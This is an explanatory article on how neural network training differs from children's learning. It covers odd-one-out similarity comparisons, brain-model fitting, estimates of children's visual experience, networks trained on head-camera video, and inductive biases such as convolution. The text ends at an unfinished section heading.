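# How neural network training differs from human learning, and what follows for using networks as models of human vision and cognition

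## How a trained network is used as a model of a person

A deep neural network is a computer program made of layers of simple units, and training sets the strengths of the connections between them. Since 2012, these networks have been the standard way for computers to recognise objects in photographs. Vision scientists and psychologists also use them as models of how people see and think, by giving a network and a person the same pictures and measuring how closely their responses agree. But networks learn differently from children, so agreement is not guaranteed, and any agreement needs interpreting.

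People and networks can be compared by showing them three photographs and seeing which one they pick as least like the others. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, but most vision networks pick the cat. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025), which reports work at Google DeepMind, attributes the networks' choice to their reliance on superficial features such as background colour and texture. Given a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, both people and networks pick the cake. Given lemons, a red telephone booth and a gazelle, people disagree among themselves.

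Psychologists call this the odd-one-out task. An ordinary vision network cannot follow the instruction, so researchers compute a choice from its activity. They feed in each picture and record the activity of one layer as a long list of numbers, which is the network's representation of that picture. They then find the two pictures with the most similar lists and count the third as the network's choice. The choice therefore depends on how similar training has made the representations of the fox, the starfish and the cat.

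### How an image network learns

Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function to the next layer. The idea came from neuroscience, but a unit is a drastic simplification of a nerve cell. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) advise against taking the "neural" in "neural network" too literally.

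The classic training material is ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people have labelled by category. The standard version has about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories. Training begins with random weights, so the first outputs are worthless. For each picture the network produces 1,000 probabilities, one per category, and a formula called the loss scores how bad they are. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label: a probability of 0.1 costs 2.3, and a probability of 0.9 costs only about 0.1. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent uses those slopes to move each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

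new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss)

The program repeats this over small batches of pictures, usually going through the whole collection many times. The researchers then freeze the weights and test the network on pictures not used in training. In 2012, the top five guesses of a network called AlexNet missed the correct label on 16.4% of 50,000 new pictures, compared with 25.8% for the previous year's winner, which was not a deep network. Wichmann and Geirhos note that the best systems were below 1% by 2023. This procedure uses no information about people apart from the labels. The labels don't indicate which categories resemble each other, for example that a fox has more in common with a cat than with a starfish.

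Networks can be trained without labels. In self-supervised learning, the training signal comes from the images themselves. One method hides part of an image and trains the network to fill it in. Another makes two altered copies of the same photograph, say by cropping and recolouring, and adjusts the weights until the copies receive similar representations. Other networks learn from photographs paired with captions, so that a picture and its description receive similar representations.

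Networks also differ in architecture, the way their units are connected. In a convolutional network, each unit receives input from a small patch of the layer below, and the network applies the same weights at every position, so an edge detector works equally well anywhere in the image. Units in higher layers respond to larger and more complicated patterns. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and, at every layer, calculates how much each patch should draw on every other patch, near or far. It has less of the spatial layout of images built in, so it has to learn more of it from data.

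A child's visual learning differs from a network's. A child receives a continuous stream through two moving eyes, much of it showing the same few rooms, faces and objects from changing angles. Adults name things only now and then. The child reaches for objects, turns them over and decides where to look next, whereas a network receives its pictures in a shuffled order that it doesn't choose. Children also have no separate training and testing phases. An infant's brain does not start from random connections, because evolution has already shaped it. These differences don't prove that the end results must differ, since two learners can reach similar representations by different routes. Measuring whether they do requires data on how people see things as related and a way to compare a network with those data.

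### The THINGS data and the odd-one-out formula

The largest store of such judgements comes from THINGS, a database of photographs of 1,854 nameable objects, natural and manmade. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.70 million odd-one-out choices over these objects, made online by 12,340 people. There are 1.06 billion possible triplets, so the collection covers fewer than one in two hundred of them. This is still enough to recover the overall structure, because each object appears in thousands of triplets with different companions.

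This task is more practical than asking people to rate similarity from one to seven because it doesn't require everyone to use a scale in the same way. The third picture also supplies a context, and averaging over many third pictures gives a measure of similarity that depends little on any one of them. Hebart and colleagues could describe most of the choices with 66 dimensions, which correspond to easily interpreted properties such as being colourful or related to animals.

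To compare a network with these data in detail, researchers need more than its single best guess, since people are often torn. They therefore turn the three similarities within a triplet into three probabilities. For pictures a, b and c, Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, in effect give each pair a score E, the exponential of the pair's similarity S divided by a setting T:

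E(a,b) = exp(S(a,b) ÷ T)

The chance that a is the odd one out is the score of the pair that leaves a out, as a share of all three scores:

p(a is the odd one out) = E(b,c) ÷ [E(b,c) + E(a,c) + E(a,b)]

So picture a is likely to be the odd one out when the *other* two, b and c, are close. The temperature, T, controls how decisive the choices are.

If fox and cat have a similarity of 2, fox and starfish 1, and cat and starfish 0, and T is 1, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives a probability of 0.67 that the starfish is the odd one out, 0.24 for the cat and 0.09 for the fox. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the starfish's probability to 0.87, and raising it to 2 lowers the probability to 0.51. Temperature changes the confidence but not the ranking. If the first two similarities are swapped, so that the fox is closer to the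 starfish than to the cat, the cat becomes the odd one out with probability 0.67 at T = 1. Most of the networks in the opening case also picked the cat.

### Why no model can score 100%

People disagree on many triplets, which limits how well any model can predict their choices. If 67% of people really choose the starfish over the fox and the cat, which get 24% and 9% between them, the best way to predict an unknown person's choice is to say "starfish" every time, and this is wrong for a third of people. The best attainable score, averaged over many triplets, is called the noise ceiling.

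Avitan and Golan estimated the ceiling from 1,000 triplets that 30 people had all judged. For each triplet, they compared each person's answer with the majority vote of the other 29, and the two matched 67.8% of the time. Other estimates for the THINGS task are within a percentage point or two of that, so people agree on about two thirds of triplets. Random guessing scores 33.3%. A network that matches human choices half the time is therefore about halfway between guessing and the ceiling.

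"Noise" is a slightly misleading name. When Hebart and colleagues gave the same person the same triplet twice, the two answers matched 86% of the time. That figure is probably too high, because the repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later and people may have remembered their first answer. Still, the gap between 86% and 68% suggests that much of the disagreement comes from stable differences between individuals. Most work with these data models the average person, and such a model cannot capture those differences.

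### Comparing similarity structures

Comparing a network with brain recordings is harder than using it to predict people's choices. A network layer may have 2,000 units and a brain scan of one region 500 measurement points, and nobody knows which unit should correspond to which point. There may be no correct pairing. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) introduced a method of the same name, now standard, that doesn't need one. It compares which pictures produce similar responses in the network with which produce similar responses in the brain region.

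Researchers present the same pictures to the network and the person. For each, they calculate how similar the responses to every pair of pictures are and enter the results in a table with one row and one column per picture. Then they correlate the two tables. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) write that such a table captures which distinctions a representation emphasises and which it plays down.

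The three animals give a small example. People find fox and cat the most similar pair, then fox and starfish, then cat and starfish. A network that relies on background might rank fox and starfish first, fox and cat second, and cat and starfish last. The rank correlation between the two orderings is 0.5, so they partly agree, but the network misplaces the pair people find most similar. Real studies use far more pairs. *Local learning is all you need* (2026), for example, compares networks with human brain scans on 515 photographs, which makes 132,355 pairs, and repeats the comparison for each network layer and each of seven brain regions.

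The human table can come from behavior instead of brain scans. People can drag pictures around a screen so that similar ones lie close together, and the distances fill the table. They can also pick the odd one out of three pictures. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* defines the similarity of two pictures as the probability that people keep them together, across all possible third pictures. The same definition applies to choices computed from a network, so the network can be tested in much the same way as a participant.

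The main attraction of this analysis in its plain form is that it has no adjustable parameters, so a network that matches the human table is unlikely to have done so by chance. The drawback is that every unit counts equally. A network might contain all the information needed to separate animals from sea creatures and still score badly because more of its units respond to backgrounds.

### Fitting a mapping from network to person

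In the other main method, researchers fit weights that translate the network's representation into human or animal responses, then score the predictions on new material. For a single nerve cell, this is ordinary linear regression, which predicts the cell's response to a picture as a weighted sum of the activity of the network's units. Researchers usually divide the score by the share of the cell's variation that is repeatable, so that random fluctuation does not count against the network. This adjusted score is the network's neural predictivity.

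For odd-one-out choices, the fitted mapping is a table of weights, W, that transforms each picture's representation before the similarities are calculated. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, set out the method that others have since followed. They use the formula above to turn the transformed similarities into probabilities, then adjust W, but not the network's own weights, to make people's observed choices as probable as possible. A penalty keeps the weights in W from growing large. The final score counts only choices among objects that were held out of the fitting entirely.

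Fitting W allows for the possibility that the network has the right features but weights them wrongly. It also adds a lot of freedom, since W has a million entries if a representation has 1,000 numbers. Avitan and Golan doubt that the network with the best score after so much fitting is always the one most like people. The literature reports agreement both before fitting, which reflects the representation that training produced, and after fitting, which reflects what a simple readout can extract from it.

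### The 2014 result

Fitted mappings made networks the leading models of high-level vision, particularly of inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the late stage of the primate visual pathway for recognising objects. Researchers already had workable models of the pathway's first stages, where cells respond to edges, but their models of IT cortex predicted little.

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded from 168 sites in the IT cortex of macaque monkeys while the monkeys looked at 5,760 images of objects in varied positions, sizes and poses on unrelated backgrounds. They then tested thousands of small convolutional networks on the same images, measuring how well each network's output supported object recognition and how well a linear mapping from that output predicted the recorded responses. Networks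 that recognised objects better also predicted the responses better. The correlation between the two measures was 0.55 among networks with randomly drawn designs and 0.78 among networks that the team had optimised for recognition.

They next built a larger network and optimised it to recognise different objects from those in the test. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variation in IT responses, nearly twice as much as the best earlier models. The layer below the top best matched V4, the area that supplies most of IT's input. The team used brain recordings only for the final linear mapping, not to design the network.

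Yamins and colleagues tested whether IT cells simply encode categories, in which case anything that sorts objects well would predict their responses. They compared the network with a hypothetical model that had perfect access to the category labels. That model did better than chance but clearly worse than the network, so the network had captured structure in the responses beyond the categories.

The approach was attractive because a network built to solve an engineering problem had turned out to be the best available model of inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a brain area that decades of direct modelling had failed to explain. It also suggested that building better recognition systems would produce better brain models with little extra work. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) describes training a network on a task and then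 comparing it with the brain as a standard method in vision science. However, it finds that the link between recognition accuracy and IT prediction has since reversed among the most accurate networks, so that more accurate networks now predict IT less well.

### What "a good model" can mean

A claim that networks are good models of human vision can be about prediction, mechanism or learning, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

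Prediction is the easiest to test. A model predicts well if it accurately forecasts what people choose or how cells respond when given new material. Matching the overall human error rate is much easier than making mistakes on the same individual pictures as people do, so the second is a stricter test. For some purposes, such as building a device that decodes brain signals, accurate prediction is all that matters.

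A model can also predict people's choices well without explaining them. A table listing the majority choice for every possible triplet of THINGS objects would reach the noise ceiling but contain no theory of vision. Statistical models fitted directly to the choices reach about 64%, close to the ceiling, but unlike networks they don't process images. Avitan and Golan point out that these models cannot handle new images and do not explain how the representations arise.

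A model is good in the mechanistic sense if it gets from picture to response by the same kind of steps as a person. In the opening case, a system that compares kinds of animal and a system that compares backgrounds could both pick the cake as the odd one out from the tapir, the sheep and the cake. Only a triplet on which the two strategies give different answers can distinguish them. Wichmann and Geirhos, reviewing such evidence in 2023, judged networks to be highly valuable tools but not yet adequate models of human object recognition, partly because scientists cannot readily explain decisions produced by millions of connections. They concede, though, that a system as complicated as the brain may not have a simple model that also predicts well.

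The claim about learning is that the network shows how the ability comes about. Yamins and colleagues come close to this claim when they describe IT cortex as the product of an evolutionary and developmental process that selected for recognition performance. Their result supports the idea that pressure to recognise objects, in a suitable architecture, is enough to produce responses resembling those in IT cortex. It is weaker evidence that this pressure shaped the brain, since, as Linsley and colleagues note, networks trained without labels also predict neural responses well. It provides almost no evidence about how children learn to recognise objects. A network could match adult vision in its choices and inner workings after training that no infant goes through, so a claim about learning has to be tested by comparing the learning itself, starting with how much experience each learner needs.

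## How much experience a child and a network need

Data efficiency is how much a learner can do with a given amount of experience. Children have a reputation for being far more data-efficient than networks, and they mostly deserve it. But the size of the gap depends heavily on whether experience is measured in images, hours of looking, distinct objects or labels. A toddler may have seen more images than ImageNet contains, but those images show far fewer objects and few come with a label.

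### Turning waking hours into views

Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, estimated how many images children have seen so that they could compare children with networks. A simplified version of their calculation, for a child on their fifth birthday, starts by assuming 12 waking hours a day. Infants average 11.5 waking hours in their first year and adults 16.5, so 12 is a reasonable round figure for early childhood.

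5 years × 365 days × 12 hours = 21,900 hours, or about 79 million seconds

The next assumption is how often a child gets a new view. People take in most visual information during fixations, when the eyes stay nearly still. Four- to six-year-olds make about 2.56 fixations per second when they look at pictures. Applying that rate from birth probably overcounts, since the rate rises with age. Many fixations in a row also land on the same wall or toy, so Huber and colleagues also made lower counts that assumed one new view every second, every eight seconds or every minute.

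| A new view arrives | Views by age five | Against ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures | Against 115 million presentations |
|---|---|---|---|
| every fixation | 202 million | 158 times | 1.8 times |
| every second | 79 million | 62 times | 0.7 times |
| every 8 seconds | 9.9 million | 7.7 times | 0.09 times |
| every minute | 1.3 million | 1.0 times | 0.01 times |

The last column counts every presentation of an image, including repeats. Ninety passes through ImageNet make 115 million presentations, and the training program usually crops or recolours each picture differently on each pass.

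Depending on how experience is counted, a five-year-old has had anywhere from a hundredth of an ImageNet network's experience to 158 times as much. Huber and colleagues find the moderate counts most plausible. If the child gets one view per second, it has had 0.7 times as many views as the network had presentations. If it gets one view every eight seconds, it has had 7.7 times as many views as the network had distinct pictures. Neither difference is dramatic. But one of the largest networks they tested had gone twice through 3.6 billion pictures, about 36 times what the child gets even if every fixation counts.

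These comparisons count one glance around a kitchen as equal to one photograph from the internet. Experiments with video from head cameras worn by children suggest that a network learns much less from the glance.

### Recognising distorted pictures

Huber and colleagues also tested object recognition in 146 children and adolescents, aged 4 to 15, and nine adults. Participants saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then pointed to one of 16 icons, such as a dog, a boat or a clock. Some pictures were clean, some had up to 35% of their pixels turned black or white, and some had the object's local detail scrambled. Five networks, trained on between 1.3 million and 3.6 billion pictures, classified the same images.

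The four- to six-year-olds were already more robust than the two networks trained only on ImageNet, which fell short by 15% to 30%. By the higher estimates, these children and networks had received about the same amount of input. Networks trained on 14 million pictures or more did much better and sometimes beat the adults. The network trained on 3.6 billion pictures was around 65% accurate on the harder images, about the same as 13- to 15-year-olds. But it was trained on 7.2 billion presentations, while the teenagers had made at most 779 million fixations.

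In one comparison the gap nearly disappears. The network trained on 14 million pictures matched six- to seven-year-olds, who have seen about 13 million views, counting one every eight seconds.

Even when children and networks were equally accurate, they often found different pictures hard. Huber and colleagues measured how consistently two observers got the same images right and wrong, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On distorted pictures, agreement was 0.36 between people of different ages and 0.13 between networks and people. When an object's shape and texture conflicted, children of every age went by shape, as adults do and most networks don't.

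The comparison somewhat favours people. The researchers used only pictures that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments, because they didn't want to discourage the children. Each experiment also had only three adults.

Findings differ somewhat on how early robustness matures. *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood* puts adult-like recognition under noise, clutter and odd lighting at ten years or later. The two claims are partly about different measures. Huber's youngest group was less accurate than the adults even on clean pictures, mainly because of particular categories such as clocks, of which they recognised 36% and the adults 97%. But the rate at which their accuracy fell as distortion increased already looked adult-like.

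The study included nobody younger than four, so it can't distinguish what children learned to see in their first years from what was innate.

### Training a network on what one child saw

Researchers have recorded samples of children's experience, though nobody has recorded a whole childhood. SAYCam contains over 500 hours of video from cameras that three children, known as S, A and Y, wore for about two hours a week between roughly 6 and 32 months of age, a longer period than most such collections cover. Other researchers can use the recordings freely, according to *SAYCam*, the paper that introduced them. BabyView is newer and larger, with sharper video and better sound. Its 2025 release has 868 hours from 34 children aged about five months to five years.

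In *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020) showed that ordinary self-supervised training on SAYCam produces useful high-level visual categories. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) measured how useful the learned representations are. They trained a separate network on each child's SAYCam video, with no labels and no built-in knowledge of objects. They then froze the weights and tested the representations on nine tasks, including recognising objects and places and marking which pixels belong to which object. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network in the same way on all of ImageNet and on random 10% and 1% samples of it.

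The children's networks reached 65% to 70% of the performance of the network trained on all of ImageNet, while an untrained network reached 19%. Child S's network reached 69.7%, the same as the network trained on a tenth of ImageNet.

Child S's 194 hours of video, sampled at five frames a second, come to about 3.5 million frames, nearly three times the number of images in ImageNet. These frames were about as useful for training as 128,000 photographs, or roughly 27 frames to one photograph. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, which explains much of the difference. The child's network was inefficient per image, but it looks much better per hour, since all of SAYCam amounts to only about 40 days of waking life.

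Training on video from a child's point of view gave these networks no particular advantage. Networks trained on 200 hours of video from adults' head cameras scored 65.6%, and those trained on 200 hours of short, varied YouTube clips scored 74.5%. The networks trained on the children's video were also more sensitive to backgrounds and less sensitive to objects than the network trained on all of ImageNet. Networks trained on small samples of ImageNet had the same weakness, so Orhan and Lake suspect that learning to ignore the background requires seeing objects against many different backgrounds.

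The 70% figure looks better than it is for two reasons. The researchers mostly got answers from the frozen networks by training a small extra layer on labelled examples, a kind of training toddlers don't get. The networks also performed well below humans. In 2021 Orhan had extrapolated that the self-supervised methods of the time would need millions of years of natural visual experience to recognise objects as well as people do, an estimate that Huber and colleagues cite.

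That estimate applies to particular methods, and other methods can give very different results. Shi, Cai and Stefanov (2025), in *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?*, compared networks trained on the same 194 hours of video from child S. On a test with 12 kinds of toy, a network trained to give similar representations to altered copies of an image scored 81%, while one trained to fill in hidden parts of video clips scored 33%.

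### Few objects, many views

The children's video has little variety. Infants generalise from examples that vary very little, although conventional wisdom in machine learning is that good generalisation comes from variety in the training set. The psychologist Carolyn Mervis kept a diary of what her one-year-old son saw and heard. A lifelike toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald Duck sweet dispenser dominated his experience of ducks.

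Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025), in *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, checked whether his experience was typical. They drew 11,549 images from head-camera video of 87 mealtimes from 14 infants aged 7 to 11 months. Trained coders identified every individual object in eight categories whose names children learn early, such as cup, spoon and chair. Across all of an infant's meals, the most common single object made up 48% of the views of its category on average, and the three most common made up 78%. The most common object's share was 75% for tables but only 29% for chairs.

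These repeated views varied widely. The same cup appears upright, upside down, half hidden and in the dishwasher, and two views of it can differ more than views of two different cups. When Ramirez and colleagues linked the most similar images to one another, they found dense clusters with sparser connections between them, a structure they call "lumpy".

To test whether lumpiness could help a learner, the researchers built small artificial training sets, some with 3,600 images of six types of object, such as cars and chairs, and others with 1,500 images of the faces of six kinds of animal. In the lumpy version of each set, a few individual objects or animals supplied most of the images, in many different views. In the uniform version, all individuals appeared equally often. The researchers trained three networks from scratch, with labels, and tested them on individuals that were not in the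 training set. Every network did better with the lumpy version, for both objects and faces.

The advantage was small, and Ramirez and colleagues are cautious about it. The networks had clear labels, which infants don't, and nobody has yet tested whether infants learn better from lumpy or uniform training sets. Still, uniform sampling never did better in these experiments, although it is supposed to. A count of distinct objects therefore probably understates how much a child learns from a handful of cups.

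### The Zero-shot World Model

The strongest result so far from children's video comes from the Zero-shot World Model, a network with a different training task (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026, *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*). "Zero-shot" means that the network performs a task without training on examples of that task.

Training uses pairs of video frames between 150 and 450 milliseconds apart. The program cuts each frame into 1,024 small square patches. The network receives the whole first frame and a random 10% of the patches from the second, about 100, and predicts the complete second frame. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and real pixels.

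The first frame already shows what everything looks like, so the few patches from the second frame mainly add information about how things have moved. If one of those patches shows the rim of a cup slightly to the left of where it was, the network can predict the rest of the frame well only by moving the whole cup and leaving the table where it is. It therefore has to learn which pixels tend to move together.

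After training, the researchers get answers by running the network twice and comparing the outputs. To find which pixels belong to a cup, they shift one patch of it slightly, as if the cup had moved, and run the prediction again. In the new prediction, the rest of the cup moves too and the background stays put, so the pixels that moved belong to the cup. To follow a point from one frame to the next, they add a small mark to it in the first frame and see where the mark appears in the predicted second frame. Applying the same procedure to left-eye and right-eye views gives depth, because nearer things shift more between the two.

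Aw and colleagues trained the network on BabyView's 868 hours, about three months of waking experience, and tested it on four abilities:

- **Motion.** It was competitive with specialised systems at following points in real videos, and slightly worse than them on synthetic ones.
- **Depth.** It was right more than 90% of the time about which of two points was farther away. It had a stereo pair of images to work with, and only a supervised system that also used two images did better.
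- **Objects.** It marked out objects about as well as some supervised systems, but less well than SAM2, which learned from a very large number of human annotations.
- **Simple physics.** It came close to 100% on most categories of short scenes in which a hand moves one or two objects. The bar was low, since a prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than the starting frame was.

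They then trained the same design on 132 hours of recordings from a single child, made between 9 and 30 months of age. It performed about as well on most tasks, even when it went through the recordings only once in roughly the order they were made. Networks trained with the hidden patches spread evenly over both frames did much worse. The original network also did much worse when the team replaced the run-twice procedure with a simpler way of reading out answers. The efficiency therefore depended on both the training task and the readout.

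Training the Zero-shot World Model on the narrower BabyView data instead of standard video collections also only slightly reduced how well its internal activity predicted recordings from the higher visual areas of humans and monkeys. The model lost about 2% of its best score, while V-JEPA2, a leading self-supervised video network, lost 10.4%.

Aw and colleagues compared the network only with other computer systems, most of them trained with labels, and did not test any children. They explain that few tests allow a direct comparison, and that people would probably get near-perfect scores. So the work shows that one child's video can train a network to rival engineered systems on these tasks, but it leaves open whether the network sees as a toddler does. For example, the network learned to judge depth early in training and to outline objects late, but the team warns that this order partly reflects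 how hard each test is. The network also doesn't learn names or categories, and because it processes two frames at a time, it can't track an object that disappears behind something.

### Evolution as hidden training data

Aw and colleagues wrote the run-twice procedures by hand instead of having the network learn them. They suggest that such procedures might correspond to circuits that evolution has wired into the brain. This raises the objection that every comparison so far started counting the child's experience too late, leaving out evolution.

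The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that animals are born with highly structured brains, shaped by natural selection over hundreds of millions of years, and that many can do a great deal within hours of birth. On this view, a newborn resembles a network that has already had most of its training, and childhood learning is closer to a final adjustment. Comparing a five-year-old's 79 million seconds with a randomly initialised network's training set would therefore leave out most of the child's data.

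The argument has a limit, which Zador called the genomic bottleneck. The human genome has about three billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes of information, while the brain has about a hundred trillion connections. The genome can't list them all, so whatever evolution contributes must reach the child as compact rules for growing and training a brain. Aw and colleagues argue that their scaffold could fit within this limit, because it consists of an architecture, a learning rule and a few short programs, and the network learns everything about particular scenes from the video.

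Ancestral experience is also a poor match for training data, because descendants don't inherit what their ancestors saw. Natural selection depends only on which variants reproduced, and that provides far less information than an error calculated for every picture. Adding up everything our ancestors saw would therefore greatly overstate what evolution contributed.

If the child's total should include evolution, the network's should include the decades researchers have spent trying out architectures, image alterations and training settings, and keeping the ones that worked on large collections of photographs. The Zero-shot World Model's 10% rule is one product of this trial and error.

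Experiments can at least test which parts of a child's biological inheritance are necessary. Orhan and Lake found that networks with very general architectures grouped animals, vehicles and food sensibly after training on a few weeks' worth of one child's video. They suggest that some inborn biases psychologists have proposed, such as an ability to pick out objects, may not be needed. But their networks were imperfect at picking out objects, so they leave the question open. They also point out that the test could make the child's task look easier or harder than it is. Gradient descent may be a more powerful learning method than anything available to the brain, which would make the task look too easy. It could also look too hard, because a child is helped by choosing where to look and what to pick up, and a network that watches passively can't choose.

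Researchers can ignore evolution when they measure how much experience an individual child needs, which is remarkably little. To explain why children need so little, they have to take evolution into account, and a randomly initialised network is then the wrong stand-in for a newborn.

### Learning words from the same recordings

Evolution can't have supplied English vocabulary, so words are a cleaner test of learning from experience. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) used 61 hours of video recorded from child S between 6 and 25 months of age, about 1% of the child's waking hours in that period. The video provided 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

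The researchers trained two networks together, one for images and one for utterances. Training made the representations of a frame and an utterance more similar if they occurred at the same time, and less similar if they didn't. The researchers then gave the system a word, such as "ball", and four frames from the child's recordings, and took the frame whose representation was most similar to the word's as its answer. It was right 61.6% of the time on 22 common words, where guessing would score 25%. After training on randomly shuffled pairs of frames and utterances, the score fell to 26.7%, so the system had learned from words and sights occurring together. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored only 66.7% on the same test.

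On photographs of single objects against a white background, however, the child-trained system scored 34.7% across 64 words, while CLIP scored 99.4%. Labels again helped more than ordinary experience, and Vong and colleagues estimate that one direct label was worth at least seven examples from natural speech.

Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, repeated the work on all three SAYCam children. Automatic transcription gave them 266,000 utterances across the three children, about seven times as many as before, but each system learned from only one child's data. For child S, the data grew about 3.5-fold, and the score on the original 22 words rose only from 61.6% to 63.2%. Training on automatic transcripts of just the original videos gave 56.9%, so the extra data helped a little. On a new test with 41 words, the best systems for S, Y and A scored 51%,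 49% and 43%. Vong and Lake suspect that A's system did worst because A's parents often talked to each other about things that were not in view.

The journal version (Vong and Lake, 2026), published in August, added tests across children and on other kinds of images. The learned words carried over to some extent in both.

A larger study found much less learning. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of vision-language network on BabyView and tested them on nouns, adjectives and simple grammar. The networks scored 50.5% and 53.6%, where guessing would score 50%. The same designs scored 62% and 67% when trained on a similar amount of captioned photographs.

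The main reason seems to be that people rarely talk about what the child is looking at. In *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 325 hours of speech from 19 BabyView families and found that only 12.6% of utterances closely matched the scene, with a share of about 8% in some families and 16% in others. Lin and colleagues tested the effect directly by mismatching captions in their photograph collection. The networks did worse as more of the captions were mismatched.

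The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Vong and colleagues tested common words on frames from the same child's home. Lin and colleagues included rare words and whole sentences, and their test images did not come from the child's recordings. The system from the 2024 study had learned some of the vocabulary of one household, and even in that study it did poorly on photographs taken elsewhere. Infants do better, because before they are twelve months old they look towards the right picture when they hear a familiar word, even if they have never seen that particular object.

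### The gap in words

The gap between a network's experience and a child's is larger for language than for vision. Vong and Lake estimate that language models train on billions or even trillions of words, while a child hears millions. A model trained on a trillion words has received 100,000 times as many as a child who has heard ten million. Changing the unit of measurement brought the figures for images close together, but no unit does that for language.

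One response is to train language models on less text. BabyLM, a competition for training models on amounts of text closer to a child's, sets the limit at 10 million to 100 million words. Lin and colleagues recently used a smaller and messier source, the transcripts of BabyView's recordings. They trained one model to fill in missing words and another to predict the next word, then tested how well each could distinguish correct sentences from altered ones. Chance was 50%, and the first model scored 72.9% on grammar and the second 61.7%. The same kind of fill-in model scored 71.1% on grammar after training on photograph captions, so everyday family speech was no worse a source for learning grammar. It was clearly worse for learning meaning, with a score of 71.8% against 81.4% for captions.

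Training the models further on the matching video did not improve their language, and usually made it slightly worse. Children hear their few million words while they look at things, handle them and follow other people's gaze, and many psychologists expect this to make up for some of the text that networks get and children don't. Current networks can't yet use this extra information. Lin and colleagues think part of the remedy is better learning signals, such as where a speaker is looking or pointing, and what happens when the child acts on an object.

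## What networks and people generalise from

How much experience a learner needs depends partly on what it takes from each example. Many rules fit any finite set of examples, so the examples alone can't determine which rule to apply to a new case. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one of those rules.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars appear only in the top right or bottom left corner, and moons only in the top left or bottom right. Sorting by shape and sorting by corner both get every training picture right. A star in the top left corner is a star by shape but a moon by corner, so it shows which rule a learner uses. A simple network in which every unit receives every pixel went by corner. People would go by shape, and most would probably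 never notice the corners.

The preference can come from several places. The architecture can make a rule easy or hard to express. The training data can eliminate a rule, as when stars appear in every corner and sorting by corner no longer works. The objective affects what a network keeps, since one that only has to name the category can discard everything else about the picture, while one that has to fill in missing parts must keep track of both shape and position. Earlier learning also matters, and someone who has spent years hearing objects named already expects names to go with shapes. With a network, researchers can change one of these factors and hold the rest fixed, which they can't do with a child.

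### What convolution gives a network before training

Convolution is the best-studied built-in bias. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. A layer of 64 units that each received all of them would need about 9.6 million weights. A convolutional layer with 64 filters, each covering a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, needs only 1,728, because each filter covers a small patch and is reused at every position. This design assumes that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image.

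A filter on a single row of pixels shows what the shared weights do. Suppose the filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. The row 0 0 1 1 1 has an edge after the second pixel, and the filter's output is 0 1 0 0. Moving the edge one step to the right gives 0 0 0 1 1, and the output becomes 0 0 1 0. The response has moved with the edge:

filter(shifted image) = shifted filter(image)

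Mathematicians call this property equivariance. If the next layer keeps only the largest response in the row, its output is 1 in both cases, and the edge's position is lost. A network built this way would struggle to sort stars and moons by which corner of the image they appear in, but could easily sort them by their edges. Real networks are only approximately equivariant, because they shrink the image between layers and because units near the image border can detect the border.

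Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner (2025), in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo*, tested how well this structure predicts brain responses without any training on images. They built networks with random weights, widened them by adding units, and fitted a linear mapping from the networks' activity to responses in the visual cortex of monkeys and people. Convolutional networks predicted the responses better as they grew wider, provided that they also merged neighbouring positions from layer to layer. Widening did little for transformers, fully connected networks, or convolutional networks stripped of key properties. The extra freedom that width gives the fitted mapping can't explain the improvement, because the other architectures also grew wider and gained much less.

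Evolution could plausibly give a newborn a head start of this kind, since a rule such as "connect to small patches, treat all positions alike and merge neighbours" is short enough for the genome to encode. But a brain can't copy connection strengths from one place to another as a convolutional network does, so it has to grow or learn similar detectors separately for each part of the visual field.

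Convolution also makes small local patterns easy to use. Brendel and Bethge (2019) built a network that classifies patches of 33 by 33 pixels separately and adds up the results, ignoring where the patches were. The correct label was among its top five guesses 87.6% of the time, slightly better than AlexNet, which processes the whole picture. So a network can do well on ImageNet using local patterns such as fur, feathers and wheel rims, without representing the shape of a whole animal or car.

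### The cue-conflict test

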